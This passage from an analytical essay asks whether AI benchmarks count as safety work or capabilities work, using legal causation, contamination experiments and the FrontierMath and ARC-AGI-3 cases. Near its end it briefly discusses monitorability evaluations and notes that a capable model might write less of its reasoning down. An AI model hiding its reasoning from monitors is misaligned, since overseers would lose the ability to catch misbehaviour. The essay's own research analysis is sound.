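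The result is also a problem for the second view. The model got better at the leaderboard but not in general, although the leaderboard's capabilities correlation of 62.1% might suggest that the two would improve together. The experiment used one small model and a language model as the judge. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but it is hard to attribute the large gain in the win rate to that.

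The leaderboard can affect which model people use even when nobody trains on its data. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which scores to publish. If 27 versions are equally good and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest-rated one will on average appear about 20 points better than it is. A developer that releases that version has used the leaderboard to choose the model's parameters, even though a random choice would have been just as good.

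### Decisions between the work and the model

No published technique changes a model until somebody decides to use it, and this is as true of training methods as of benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that most image classifiers in practical use do without adversarial training because of its costs. The loss of accuracy that counts in the method's favour therefore occurs in very few of them. For a single use,

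expected effect on capabilities = probability of use × effect if used

The laboratory comparison measures only the effect that a training method or benchmark has if it is used, not how likely it is to be used. People tend to forget that likelihood with a method, because the author has already applied the method once to get the result. They notice it with a benchmark, because the author has usually only run the benchmark and recorded the scores.

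The number of decisions between a benchmark and a better model matters, but it isn't a reliable measure of how large the benchmark's effect will be. Training on a benchmark's tasks requires only the developer's decision to do so. For an investor's reaction to a graph to improve a model, the investor has to buy shares, the developer has to spend the money on research, and the research has to succeed. If each of these steps is 90% likely given the previous one, the whole chain has a probability of 73%. A single decision to train might have a probability of 10%. The longer chain would then matter more, unless its effect was much smaller.

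The first view relies on a real difference in kind, but the difference is between two effects that work can have, rather than between training methods and benchmarks. One effect is the change in a model when someone applies a procedure to it, which a laboratory can measure by comparing the model with an untreated copy. The other is what people do because the work exists, which no laboratory comparison of models can capture. RLHF had both effects, and the dispute about it was almost entirely about what people did. SWE-bench can also have both once a developer adds the training step. Training methods and benchmarks differ in degree, by how many decisions other people must make before a model changes and how likely those decisions are.

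Someone who holds the first view could accept this and apply the test only to effects that a laboratory can measure. But that rule would cover a benchmark used as a training environment and leave out any effect ChatGPT's success had on investment in AI.

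## Which uses by other people should count

If the test counts other people's decisions, it needs a rule for how many of their later effects to include, because that can decide whether a benchmark passes or fails. For example, a benchmark may lead a developer to train on its tasks, the better model may impress an investor, and the investor's money may pay for a data centre that trains the next model.

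### Three places to stop

The narrowest rule counts only what the authors do, including the tools they release. If they publish fast software for running models along with their tasks, the speedup counts, as it did for Jiminy Cricket. If a developer later trains a model on the tasks, that doesn't count. Authors can check their own acts before publishing, and the rule doesn't hold them responsible for what other people do. But running a benchmark doesn't change the model, so unless the tools themselves help with safety, the safety benefit is zero and any speedup counts against the benchmark. A benchmark with slow software would then do better than the same benchmark with fast software.

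A wider rule also counts foreseeable uses of the benchmark itself. It covers people who run the benchmark, train on its tasks, copy its procedure for making tasks or act on scores they got with it, as long as a careful author could have predicted this at the time. For example, a safety team's use of the benchmark to improve a safeguard counts as a benefit, and a developer's use of it to improve planning counts as a downside. The rule leaves out people who only hear about the results, such as investors, even though many authors could predict that investors will read about their benchmark. Requiring actual use keeps the list short enough to examine.

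The widest rule counts every effect that publication makes more or less likely, however remote, weighted by its probability. Coincidences still don't count. Suppose two engineers meet at a workshop about a benchmark and start an AI company. They might never have met without the benchmark, but its developers had no reason to expect more new companies from this workshop than from whatever the engineers would otherwise have attended. The benchmark's expected effect was therefore about zero.

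An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a legal theory that treats coincidences in much the same way. If someone wrongfully delays a passenger, who then has to take a later plane and dies when it crashes, the delay is not an "adequate cause" of the death under this theory, because it didn't substantially raise the chance of dying in a crash.

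### Where the 2022 texts stop

Hendrycks and Mazeika don't choose among these rules. The phrase "or facilitate research towards" in their questionnaire must cover at least some uses by others, because facilitating research means making it easier for whoever does it. They also ask how the work might hasten capabilities or existential risk, and they set no limit on the number of steps between the work and that effect. In one completed form, they mention that better anomaly detectors could help entrench totalitarian regimes.

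A companion essay from the same year gives less weight to such indirect effects. It considers whether safety work could hasten the danger by making AI easier to sell, since companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe. This could happen even if no model became more capable. The essay calls this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. It adds that worrying about anything that might bring the danger closer "proves too much", because any discussion of existential risk draws attention to AI and could attract investment. That is a poor reason to give up on safety or to let only a few people know about it.

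An argument proves too much if it would also establish something that nobody should accept. The reply succeeds against someone who demands that safety work have no bad remote effects at all, but not against someone who adds up the good and bad ones. That person can count the extra investment as a harm and still accept discussing the risk, because the benefits of discussing it may well be larger.

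The claim about size also offers only limited reassurance about benchmarks, because an effect can be much smaller than that of direct capabilities work and still be larger than a particular benchmark's safety benefit. The essay was also discussing systems that sell better because they are safer, whereas investors can learn from a benchmark that systems are becoming more capable. And the dispute about ChatGPT and investment suggests that attention isn't always a minor influence.

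Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the related risk that safety work creates a false sense of security and so leads companies to deploy models earlier. They reply that many companies plainly lacked credible safety efforts at the time, and many had no safety research team. But they want researchers to watch for the problem in future. They therefore treat a remote harm as something to estimate again when circumstances change.

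### The symmetry argument

Hendrycks and Mazeika count indirect effects when they assess benefits. They call it simplistic to require all work to show that it reduces risk directly. Their reason comes from the study of engineering accidents, where older methods look for a "root cause" that sets off a chain of events ending in failure. Complex systems have feedback loops and many interacting causes, so Hendrycks and Mazeika think it more useful to ask how various factors contributed. A researcher can then claim credit for improving an organisation's attitude to safety, making safety features cheaper or changing what a field rewards, without fixing any particular fault. They say good benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable, which encourages other people to work on them.

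A benchmark does little for safety until other people use it. According to the symmetry argument, if its authors take credit for the safety research that others do with it, they should also count others' capabilities research against it. If they take credit for changes in a field's culture or in government policy, they should count changes in investment as well. The paper's list of indirect factors includes competitive pressure, which can lead teams to cut corners on safety, and a public leaderboard can add to that pressure.

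Hendrycks and Mazeika don't always count other people's uses consistently. In their form for adversarial training, they credit the paper with building up a research field by creating a metric, which required other researchers to adopt it, but they discount the capability gain other researchers got from the technique.

The argument requires the same stopping point for benefits and harms but doesn't determine which one. An invented example shows how much the result depends on using the same point for both and on which point is used. A group publishes a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within their permissions, along with software for running many agents at once. The numbers below are expected effects in safety points. Capability gains are converted with the usual slope b = 0.5, so a gain of 2 capability points counts as a loss of 1 safety point.

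| Effects added at this stage | Benefit | Cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' own acts: the software speeds up other research on agents | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Foreseeable uses: safety teams improve permission checks, and developers train agents to work for longer | 8 | 4 | +3 |
| Remote effects: legislators and new safety researchers take an interest, and so do investors | 12 | 18 | −3 |

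The benchmark fails if the group counts only its own acts, passes if the group adds foreseeable uses, and fails again if the group counts everything. If the group counts all the benefits (20) but only the harm from its own acts (1), the result is +19. A hostile critic could count all the harms (23) but only the benefit from the group's own acts (0), and get −23. The same estimates therefore support any verdict from excellent to terrible if people may stop counting benefits at one point and harms at another.

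The best reply is that the harms are usually much smaller than the benefits. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that a researcher's expected marginal impact is lower on a crowded problem, and that advancing general capabilities is "obviously not neglected". A new safety benchmark might start the first serious work on a neglected problem while giving capabilities researchers almost nothing new. This is plausible for many safety benchmarks, but it is only a reason to estimate the harm as low, and the harm should still be counted. If the remote harm in the example were 6 instead of 18, the total would be +9, with benefits and harms both counted in full.

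Another reply is based on intention. The benchmark was published to encourage safety research, so its authors may feel that this research is partly their achievement, and that a developer who uses the tasks to build a more capable agent is misusing them. Many people judge intended effects differently from side effects. This distinction might justify praising the authors for the safety research without blaming them for the agent. It is less useful for deciding whether to publish, because the agent will be just as capable whatever the authors intended.

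Harms should be traced as far as benefits even when the evidence for them is weaker, because a rough estimate is more accurate than zero when there is good reason to expect an effect. A safety team's report that a benchmark helped it improve its safeguards does deserve more confidence than a guess about investors. But the evidence for benefits isn't always better. One of the easiest uses of METR's graph to document was by investors at Sequoia.

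Uncertainty does give the authors a practical reason to stop counting both benefits and costs early. If the remote cost in the example could be anything from 6 to 30, the total would lie between +9 and −15, and the verdict would depend mainly on the number the authors know least about. If they count only foreseeable uses, they can at least ask safety teams and developers what they plan to do with the tasks. But the estimate will be biased if remote effects tend to be mostly costs or mostly benefits. If remote costs usually exceed remote benefits, as they do here, authors who stop early will publish too many benchmarks.

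### Free choices in law

Courts also have to decide how far to hold a person responsible for what someone else does next. *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives an influential answer. A "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" by a second person who means to exploit the situation and isn't acting in concert with the first normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. Lawyers call such an intervention a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

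*Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a criminal law blog, explains how the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the principle in *R v Kennedy*. A man prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to another resident of his hostel, who injected himself and died. The Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the other man had chosen to inject himself and knew what he was doing. They also overruled an earlier decision about a man who had held a belt tight round the victim's arm during the injection, so even helping that directly did not make him the cause of the death.

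A developer that trains on a public benchmark also makes its own informed choice. By analogy with *Kennedy*, the benchmark's authors have not caused the resulting gain, which supports counting only their own acts. But the contractor who writes programming problems for a developer acts in concert with it, so the developer's choice wouldn't relieve the contractor of responsibility. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the second person must also act independently of any motive the first supplied. Someone who sets up a leaderboard and invites companies to compete has supplied part of the motive, so the legal principle would protect them less than someone who quietly published the same tasks.

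The choice also has to be informed, and how much a person must know is open to dispute. In 2019, a jury convicted Benjamin Field of murdering a man who had died after drinking whisky and taking a sedative. The victim knew that he was drinking whisky, but the trial judge told the jury that giving him the drink could still be a cause of death unless he also knew that Field intended it to kill him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a law article, calls this direction surprising, because Field's intention did not make the drink any different from what the victim thought it was. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered a further challenge to the conviction, on the ground that the judge had misdirected the jury about causation.

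A similar doubt arises when a team trains on a benchmark because its authors call it a measure of safety, even though it mostly measures general capability. The team knows what the tasks are but not what the training will mainly improve. If the team's choice is therefore not fully informed, the benchmark's authors keep more of the responsibility.

A person can be legally responsible for a harm without causing it. Glanville Williams, a legal scholar whom the Lords quoted in *Kennedy*, distinguished principals, who cause a crime, from accomplices, who encourage or help them. The supplier in *Kennedy* couldn't be an accomplice because injecting oneself with heroin wasn't a crime in Britain. Training a more capable model isn't normally a crime either, so the law of accomplices would rarely apply to a benchmark's authors.

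*Novus Actus and Beyond* shows that courts don't apply the principle consistently. In one case, a woman poured acid over a former lover while he slept. After months of hospital treatment and constant pain, he asked doctors in Belgium to end his life, and they did. Although he was of sound mind and had made a considered decision, the Court of Appeal wanted the jury to decide whether it had been reasonably foreseeable that he would commit suicide because of his injuries. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm, not of murder. The court's test is much closer to the rule that counts foreseeable uses than to the rule that counts only the authors' own acts.

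Benchmark authors can learn only a limited amount from any of these cases. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes between using causes to attribute responsibility and using them to predict what will happen. A court attributes responsibility after the harm, but authors deciding whether to publish need a prediction, and other people's free choices can still be predictable. If the authors know that a developer will train on their tasks, the developer's freedom doesn't make the next model any less capable. Williams accepted that people can study human behaviour as the result of causes, and defended his doctrine only as a way to assign responsibility.

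Even as a rule about responsibility, the principle doesn't justify tracing benefits further than harms. Honoré's defence of it, as reported in the older entry, covers achievements as well as failures. If nobody's free choice ended anyone else's responsibility, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible. By the same reasoning, if a benchmark's creators aren't responsible for a capability gain because it resulted from a developer's free choice, the creators can't claim a safety gain that resulted from a safety researcher's free choice.

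### Research that can protect or harm

Dual-use research, which people can use for protection or for harm, raises the same question about other people's actions. In cybersecurity, for example, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend using machine learning to defend against attacks, but want researchers to keep to projects that are clearly defensive and "not easily repurposed into offensive techniques". This rule allows programs that detect threats but excludes automated penetration testers, which look for weaknesses by trying to break into a system, even though defenders can use them too.

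This rule covers what other people could do with researchers' work as well as what the researchers do themselves, and it depends partly on how much effort the misuse would take. A similar rule for benchmarks would not count uses by investors. It would be stricter about automatically scored tasks, which are easy to train on, than about questions that experts have to grade by hand.

But the cyberdefence rule excludes research without weighing its effects, which the safety-capabilities test is supposed to compare. A set of realistic hacking tasks might help a developer decide whether a model is safe to release, and might also be easy to use for training a model to attack. The rule would reject the tasks because they could be used for that training, however much they helped with the release decision.

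### Several benchmarks and one gain

A developer may look at several programming benchmarks before it decides to put more work into programming. Suppose there are three, and the work raises its model's general capabilities by 6 points. On the third view, each benchmark's dC is the difference between the gain with that benchmark and the gain without it. The answer depends on how the three worked together:

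| | dC of each benchmark | Sum of the three | dC of all three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer needed all three to persuade it | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Any one would have persuaded it | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If the developer needed all three benchmarks, each one counts as responsible for the whole gain, so the total attributed to them is three times the actual gain. If any one would have been enough, none of them counts as responsible for any of the gain, even though it required at least one.

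Courts have faced both problems. Suppose two hunters independently shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither hunter made the difference, but it seems obvious that both are responsible. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, courts hold each person liable in such cases, and usually also hold each fully liable when the harm required everyone's actions. Full liability makes sense for wrongdoers, but giving each benchmark full credit and adding up the results would greatly exaggerate how much benchmarks have advanced AI.

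Dividing the gain equally gives each of the three benchmarks 2 points, which corrects the sum. But equal shares would mislead someone deciding whether to publish a fourth. If any one of the existing three would have persuaded the developer, a fourth changes nothing, yet an equal division would assign it 1.5 points. That person would do better to ask how much the fourth benchmark would add.

Most real cases probably lie between needing all the benchmarks and needing only one. Suppose each benchmark independently has a 50% chance of persuading the developer. The first to appear adds an expected 3 points. The second matters only if the first fails, so it adds 1.5, and the third adds 0.75, for a total expected gain of 5.25. Each new benchmark adds half as much as the one before, which makes the claim about crowded fields more precise.

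Which amount matters also depends on who is deciding. The team that built the tenth benchmark could correctly say that it adds about 0.01 points. But a funder that pays for all ten should compare having all ten with having none, a difference of almost the full 6 points. If the funder approved each grant because that benchmark would add little to the other nine, it would overlook nearly all of the effect.

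Safety gains should be credited in the same way as capability gains. Suppose three benchmarks were all necessary for a safety gain of 6 points and a capability gain of 6 points, with b = 0.5. Crediting one benchmark with all of both gains gives 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3. Crediting it with a third of both gives 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If its developers claim the whole safety gain because it couldn't have happened without their benchmark, but accept only a third of the capability gain because two other benchmarks contributed, they get 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is more than either consistent method gives.

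## Whether a benchmark's effect on capabilities can be measured

However far one traces other people's uses of a benchmark, estimating dC requires some idea of what would have happened without it.

### The missing comparison

A public benchmark's effect on capabilities is hard to measure because there is no control group like the one in a drug trial. The people who build AI read the same papers and watch the same leaderboards, so the benchmark reaches nearly all of them at once.

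One substitute is to compare areas of research that have a good benchmark with areas that don't, but this can mislead because people tend to build benchmarks where they already expect progress. Suppose models would improve by 10 points a year at mathematics and 2 points a year at writing jokes, with or without a benchmark. If researchers expect this and build a benchmark only for mathematics, the benchmark will appear to have added 8 points a year when it added nothing. The choice of tasks can mislead in a similar way. The non-profit ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Scores on such tasks start low, so they have more room to rise than scores on a half-solved benchmark.

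Another substitute is to compare the same area before and after a benchmark appears, but many other things change in the meantime. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) examines the records of eight leading developers on 24 benchmarks. Each developer's median time between advances fell between 2.57 and 4.75 months. If all eight used the same benchmark and each advanced every four months, there would be two advances a month. It would be hard to tell which of them happened because of another, newly published benchmark, especially if several new benchmarks came out together.

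### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

Very fast gains after a benchmark's release may be a sign that it influenced developers. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games. An AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra. That score is comparable with the 0.50% because it came from a standard harness (the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves). Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses memory features OpenAI designed for its own models.

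General capabilities did not jump in the same way. The leading score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024.

One explanation is that steady progress can produce a sudden jump on a single benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, present the method behind the index. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with the curve

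score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply the score rises. While C is far below D, a gain in capability barely changes the score. Once C is close to D, the same gain can add tens of points.

If capability grows steadily, the ratio of the score to the remaining distance from 100% grows by the same factor each month. Going from 0.50% to 62.7% requires that ratio to grow about 335-fold. At that pace, a benchmark would go from 10% to 90% in four or five months, which is quick but not unheard of. But growth on ARC-AGI-3 was uneven. The best score was only 1.5% when Claude Opus 4.8 took the lead around the beginning of June, so the ratio had tripled in about two months, and it then grew 110-fold in the next three. Steady progress along a fixed curve doesn't fit that pattern very well. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic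 Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the test's default harness prompt had also changed and now explicitly invited models to carry notes from one action to the next, which may account for some of the later rise.

OpenAI may also have removed a particular weakness after a low benchmark score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled staff, who then examined some of the model's attempts. They noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model's parameters were the same in both runs.

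Those settings don't explain Astra's 62.7%, because the standard harness doesn't use them. But Astra may have become better at writing the notes that this harness does allow. ARC Prize found its notes unusually precise and dense. The benchmark influenced OpenAI's work if the company trained Astra to write such notes because of earlier poor results on ARC-AGI-3, but not if the skill came from training on long tasks in general. OpenAI's account predates Astra's release and doesn't settle which of these happened.

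The index might also miss a real improvement. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks are probably biased towards domains such as mathematics and reasoning, and that one number can't describe everything a model can do. Claude models, for instance, did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A model could become much better at learning unfamiliar games without its score on the index rising much.

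ARC-AGI-3 could have raised general capabilities even though the index kept rising at its earlier rate, because progress might have slowed without the benchmark. Earlier benchmarks may also have been steering developers all along, and a constant influence wouldn't change the rate. The index figures also cover thirteen months, so they could hide a short acceleration during the last six. When Ho and colleagues tried to detect accelerations in simulated data, they could usually find a doubling within two or three months, but they also got false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations without any acceleration.

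ARC Prize describes a "feedback loop" between research questions and advances in AI capabilities. This account of its benchmarks is plausible, but the scores are consistent with the benchmarks having a large effect on general capabilities or none. The scores are evidence against treating the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% as a measure of how much more capable AI became in general.

### What researchers choose to work on

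There is better evidence about which datasets researchers use. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 26,691 papers on 133 machine-learning tasks, such as sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. After allowing for the size and age of each research community, they found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The median task reached 0.60. The trend was weaker for language tasks, and its direction there varied somewhat with the statistical model.

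*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports a similar imbalance. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others, so a dataset in the popular group had about 3.5 times as many papers, on average, as one outside it. Among all the computer vision datasets in the collection, the top 5% appeared in as many papers as the rest, or 19 times as many per dataset on average. Someone estimating dC for a new benchmark should therefore expect the benchmark to influence few people, but give a lot of weight to the small chance that it becomes a standard.

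These studies show which datasets researchers concentrated on, but not what they would have done without those datasets. A team may choose a popular dataset because it suits a project they had already planned. Both studies also count papers, which are an imperfect guide to what happens inside the companies that build the most capable models.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* argues, based on interviews, computational analysis and archives covering 1956 to 2021, that benchmarking and deep learning strengthened each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which favored large-scale deep learning, and deep learning's opacity made it harder to judge research in other ways. This led to rapid progress and a "monoculture" devoted to scaling. If this is right, benchmarks may have affected capabilities mainly through the general practice of competing on them, and any one benchmark could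 have had a small effect even though their combined effect was large.

Funders have expected benchmarks to steer research. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 to draw researchers to a technology that interested the Department of Defense. The same paper says that chess led AI researchers of the 1960s to concentrate on searching deeply through possible moves. Neither example has a comparison case. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls it an "undeniable fact" that benchmarks have driven progress and cites the rivalry over ImageNet, but we can't tell from this how much later deep learning would have arrived without that rivalry.

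### What developers report

Hardy and colleagues also heard in interviews that benchmarks help teams see whether they are heading in the right direction. This supports the information route described under the third view, but testimony from a small group can't show how often a score changed a training run.

Developers' release reports give a less direct indication of a benchmark's effect on capabilities. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) takes the main results tables from five such reports and keeps the benchmarks that appear in at least two, assuming that developers consider these important evidence of capability. The benchmarks that developers report change over time. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on the older MMLU and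 MATH-500, while several recent reports favour harder tests, including ARC-AGI-3. It also warns that a developer may leave out a score because of cost or strategy. Release reports don't show how much a developer used a benchmark during training, since it can use one throughout and never report it, or run one once at the end and put it in the first table.

Ho and colleagues tested whether models do better on benchmarks that developers report than on ones they don't. They compared nine benchmarks that at least one of eight major developers had reported with ten that none had, all created since 2024. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Differences of that size were fairly common when they split the benchmarks at random (the average p-value was 0.22), so they found no statistically significant evidence of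 optimisation or selective reporting. This test can detect only gains that don't carry over to the unreported benchmarks, so it would miss a case where a developer worked on a reported benchmark and its model improved at everything.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is an unusually well-documented case of a developer paying for a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50. It was to receive only the problems in that set, which Epoch planned to use to test models independently. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role, and Epoch needed the company's permission to disclose it publicly. The benchmark's page still carries a notice from Epoch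 that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it.

This case looks much like that of the contractor who writes programming problems for a developer, except that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm how it used the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint by one of the contractors, repeats a second-hand claim that the company used them for validation, meaning that it checked versions of a model during development without training on the problems. In the discussion that followed, a participant quoted OpenAI as saying it had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of its models o1 or o3. The participant thought there had been little time to do so, because work on the dataset began around September 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 in December. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But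 he said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the separate set, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

The funding and the access are therefore well established, but the evidence about use is anecdotal on both sides. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to it, the agreement wouldn't rule out using the problems for validation, which is all a developer needs for hill-climbing.

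### Publishing half of the tasks

Some effects of publication can be measured with an ordinary experiment. Suppose a group writes 400 tasks by the same procedure and divides them at random into two sets of 200. It tests the best current model on both, publishes one set and keeps the other secret. A year later it tests the best new model:

| | Before publication | A year later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
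| Published tasks | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Secret tasks | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The effect of publishing those particular tasks is the difference between the gains:

(60 − 20) − (50 − 20) = 10 points

The two sets were equally hard to begin with, and the same new model was tested on both. General progress should raise both scores by about the same amount. The difference between the scores therefore comes from whatever helps only with the published tasks, such as answers that leaked into the training data, as in the SWE-bench audit, or changes a developer made to get those tasks right.

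With 200 tasks in each set, the standard error of the final difference is about 5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0 to 20 points. Using 1,000 tasks in each set would narrow that range to about 6 to 14 points.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, ran a laboratory version with 2,048 groups of programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and nothing in the task revealed which was right. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared how the copies did on the same task. The experiment covered two models and two programming languages. Seeing the answers raised scores by 3.22 to 10.66 points. Because the models could not have worked out the answers by reasoning, this gain came from exposure and is not evidence of a change in general capabilities.

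The group's secret tasks need to be new. If they were only disguised versions of the published ones, leaked answers would raise scores on both sets, and the difference between the scores would be too small. In Singh's results, the gain was still between 3.21 and 10.31 points when he reworded the tasks, and between 2.80 and 5.60 when he changed their structure but kept the same answers. The tasks also need to stay secret, which is difficult with a commercial model because the tester has to send them to the developer's computers. ARC Prize already reports record scores only on tasks it has not published. To measure the effect of publication, it would also need a matched public set and scores from before the release.

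The larger problem is that the experiment can't show how much of the 30 points that both sets gained was due to the benchmark. Suppose a developer sees the published tasks, decides that its models are poor at planning and spends six months improving that. The new model will do better on both sets, so the effect will cancel out along with ordinary progress. The benchmark's influence would account for 5 of the 30 points if scores would have risen from 20 to 45 without it, and for 25 if they would have risen only to 25. The experiment gives the same result, 10, in both cases.

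For the safety-capabilities test, the experiment therefore measures the less important part, since leaked answers and narrow tuning add little to general capabilities. The steering that could make models more capable in general also raises the secret score. The 10 points may understate the narrow effect, because a model trained on the published tasks may learn tricks that work on every task of that type.

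### Staggered release, event studies and disclosure

Staggering the release of benchmarks could reveal some of this steering. A group could write secret tests for ten skills, publish benchmarks for five of them chosen at random, and publish the other five a year later. Suppose that during that year, scores on the secret tests rise by an average of 30 points for the first five skills and 22 for the other five. The 8-point difference would estimate how much publication directed effort towards the first five, whether because developers competed for high scores or because they learned from their models' failures. Choosing the skills at random keeps the estimate from being skewed by people's tendency to build benchmarks where they expect progress.

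The estimate could still be wrong in either direction. If developers responded by improving planning in general, all ten skills would benefit and the difference would understate the effect. If they moved staff from the unpublished skills to the published ones, scores might rise by 4 points on the published skills and fall by 4 on the unpublished ones. The difference would then be 8 points, although models had not improved overall. An average over so few skills would also be imprecise. Releasing a benchmark to some developers before others would work less well, since there are only a handful of leading companies and they watch each other closely.

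In an event study, researchers look for a change after a particular date and use a group that the event didn't affect to estimate what would have happened anyway. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, did this for the 2012 ImageNet contest, which a deep learning system won by using graphics processors. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used the conferences outside AI to estimate how the AI conferences would have developed without the event. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, a large increase given that they averaged 23 papers a year per computer science conference.

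But the event was the unexpected success of deep learning on ImageNet, so the study can't show how many of the 44 papers depended on there being a benchmark. It does show that researchers can construct a comparison case for attention, at least when something sudden happens in one part of a field and not in others. The method would suit share prices even better, because if a result like METR's graph surprised investors, prices could react within hours, before much else had happened. An event study of capabilities would have to follow models for months, while developers made many other advances.

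Developers could tell us more about the information route, because they know what happened inside the company. They could disclose how often they ran a benchmark during training, which decisions the results changed, and whether they trained on the tasks or made similar ones. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed some information of this kind when it described its ARC-AGI-3 settings, and it credited ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model with inspiring its staff to look at the failures. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, and companies have reasons to play down how closely they trained towards a public benchmark, so outsiders would need to check their records.

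Even complete records would show only what the developer did, and its staff might have found the same weakness a month later without the benchmark. To measure the benchmark's effect, the developer could show the results to a random half of its teams and compare their progress with that of the other teams on secret tests of general capabilities. The teams that saw the results would have to keep them from the others, and the developer would have to accept that half of its teams lacked information they might need.

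## How the choice of view changes the classification of benchmarks

Funders and prize judges have to decide whether a benchmark counts as safety work long before anyone could run experiments like these. Their answer often depends on which of the three views they hold. The table below classifies five benchmarks under each view, along with one type of monitorability evaluation, which tests whether a reader of a model's written reasoning can tell when the model is misbehaving.

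| | First view: does the result help with safety decisions? | Second view: do more capable models get better safety scores? | Third view: what will people do because it exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Test doesn't apply; slightly useful | Yes, so capabilities | Mostly capabilities work, but little of it |
| WMDP | Test doesn't apply; useful | No, so safety | Mostly safety work |
| Cybench | Test doesn't apply; useful | No, if hacking skill counts as unsafe, so safety | Both kinds of work |
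| Humanity's Last Exam | Test doesn't apply; slightly useful | Yes, so capabilities | Mostly capabilities work |
| METR's time-horizon suite | Test doesn't apply; useful | Depends on whether a longer horizon counts as less safe | Disputed |
| Monitorability evaluation | Test doesn't apply; useful | Unclear | Mostly safety work |

Under the first view, the safety-capabilities test applies to none of the six, because running a benchmark leaves the model unchanged. The column therefore also gives a rough idea of how valuable each benchmark's results are. A model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, which is worth knowing before release. Government institutes have used Cybench to test models before release, and METR has used time horizons to judge whether further development would be risky. A company that relies on reading its models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour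 needs to know how often that fails. It is harder to name a safety decision that would depend on the other two. A developer can largely predict a TruthfulQA score from a model's general ability, and nobody would hold back a model because it could answer the Humanity's Last Exam question about how many tendons a bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

For the second view, correlations have been measured only for TruthfulQA (81.2%) and WMDP (strongly negative, because Ren and colleagues count hazardous knowledge as unsafe). The other entries are inferences. More capable models should answer more exam questions, solve more of Cybench's tasks and have longer time horizons, so the classification depends on whether one reverses the scale and counts lower scores as safer. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes tests for capabilities people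 consider "risky" as one kind of safety evaluation, which makes reversing the scale natural for hacking and unnatural for an academic exam. Time horizon is in between, since a model with a long one could do a lot of unsupervised damage or a lot of ordinary office work. Monitorability could rise or fall with capability, because a more capable model might explain its reasoning more clearly or might need to write less of it down.

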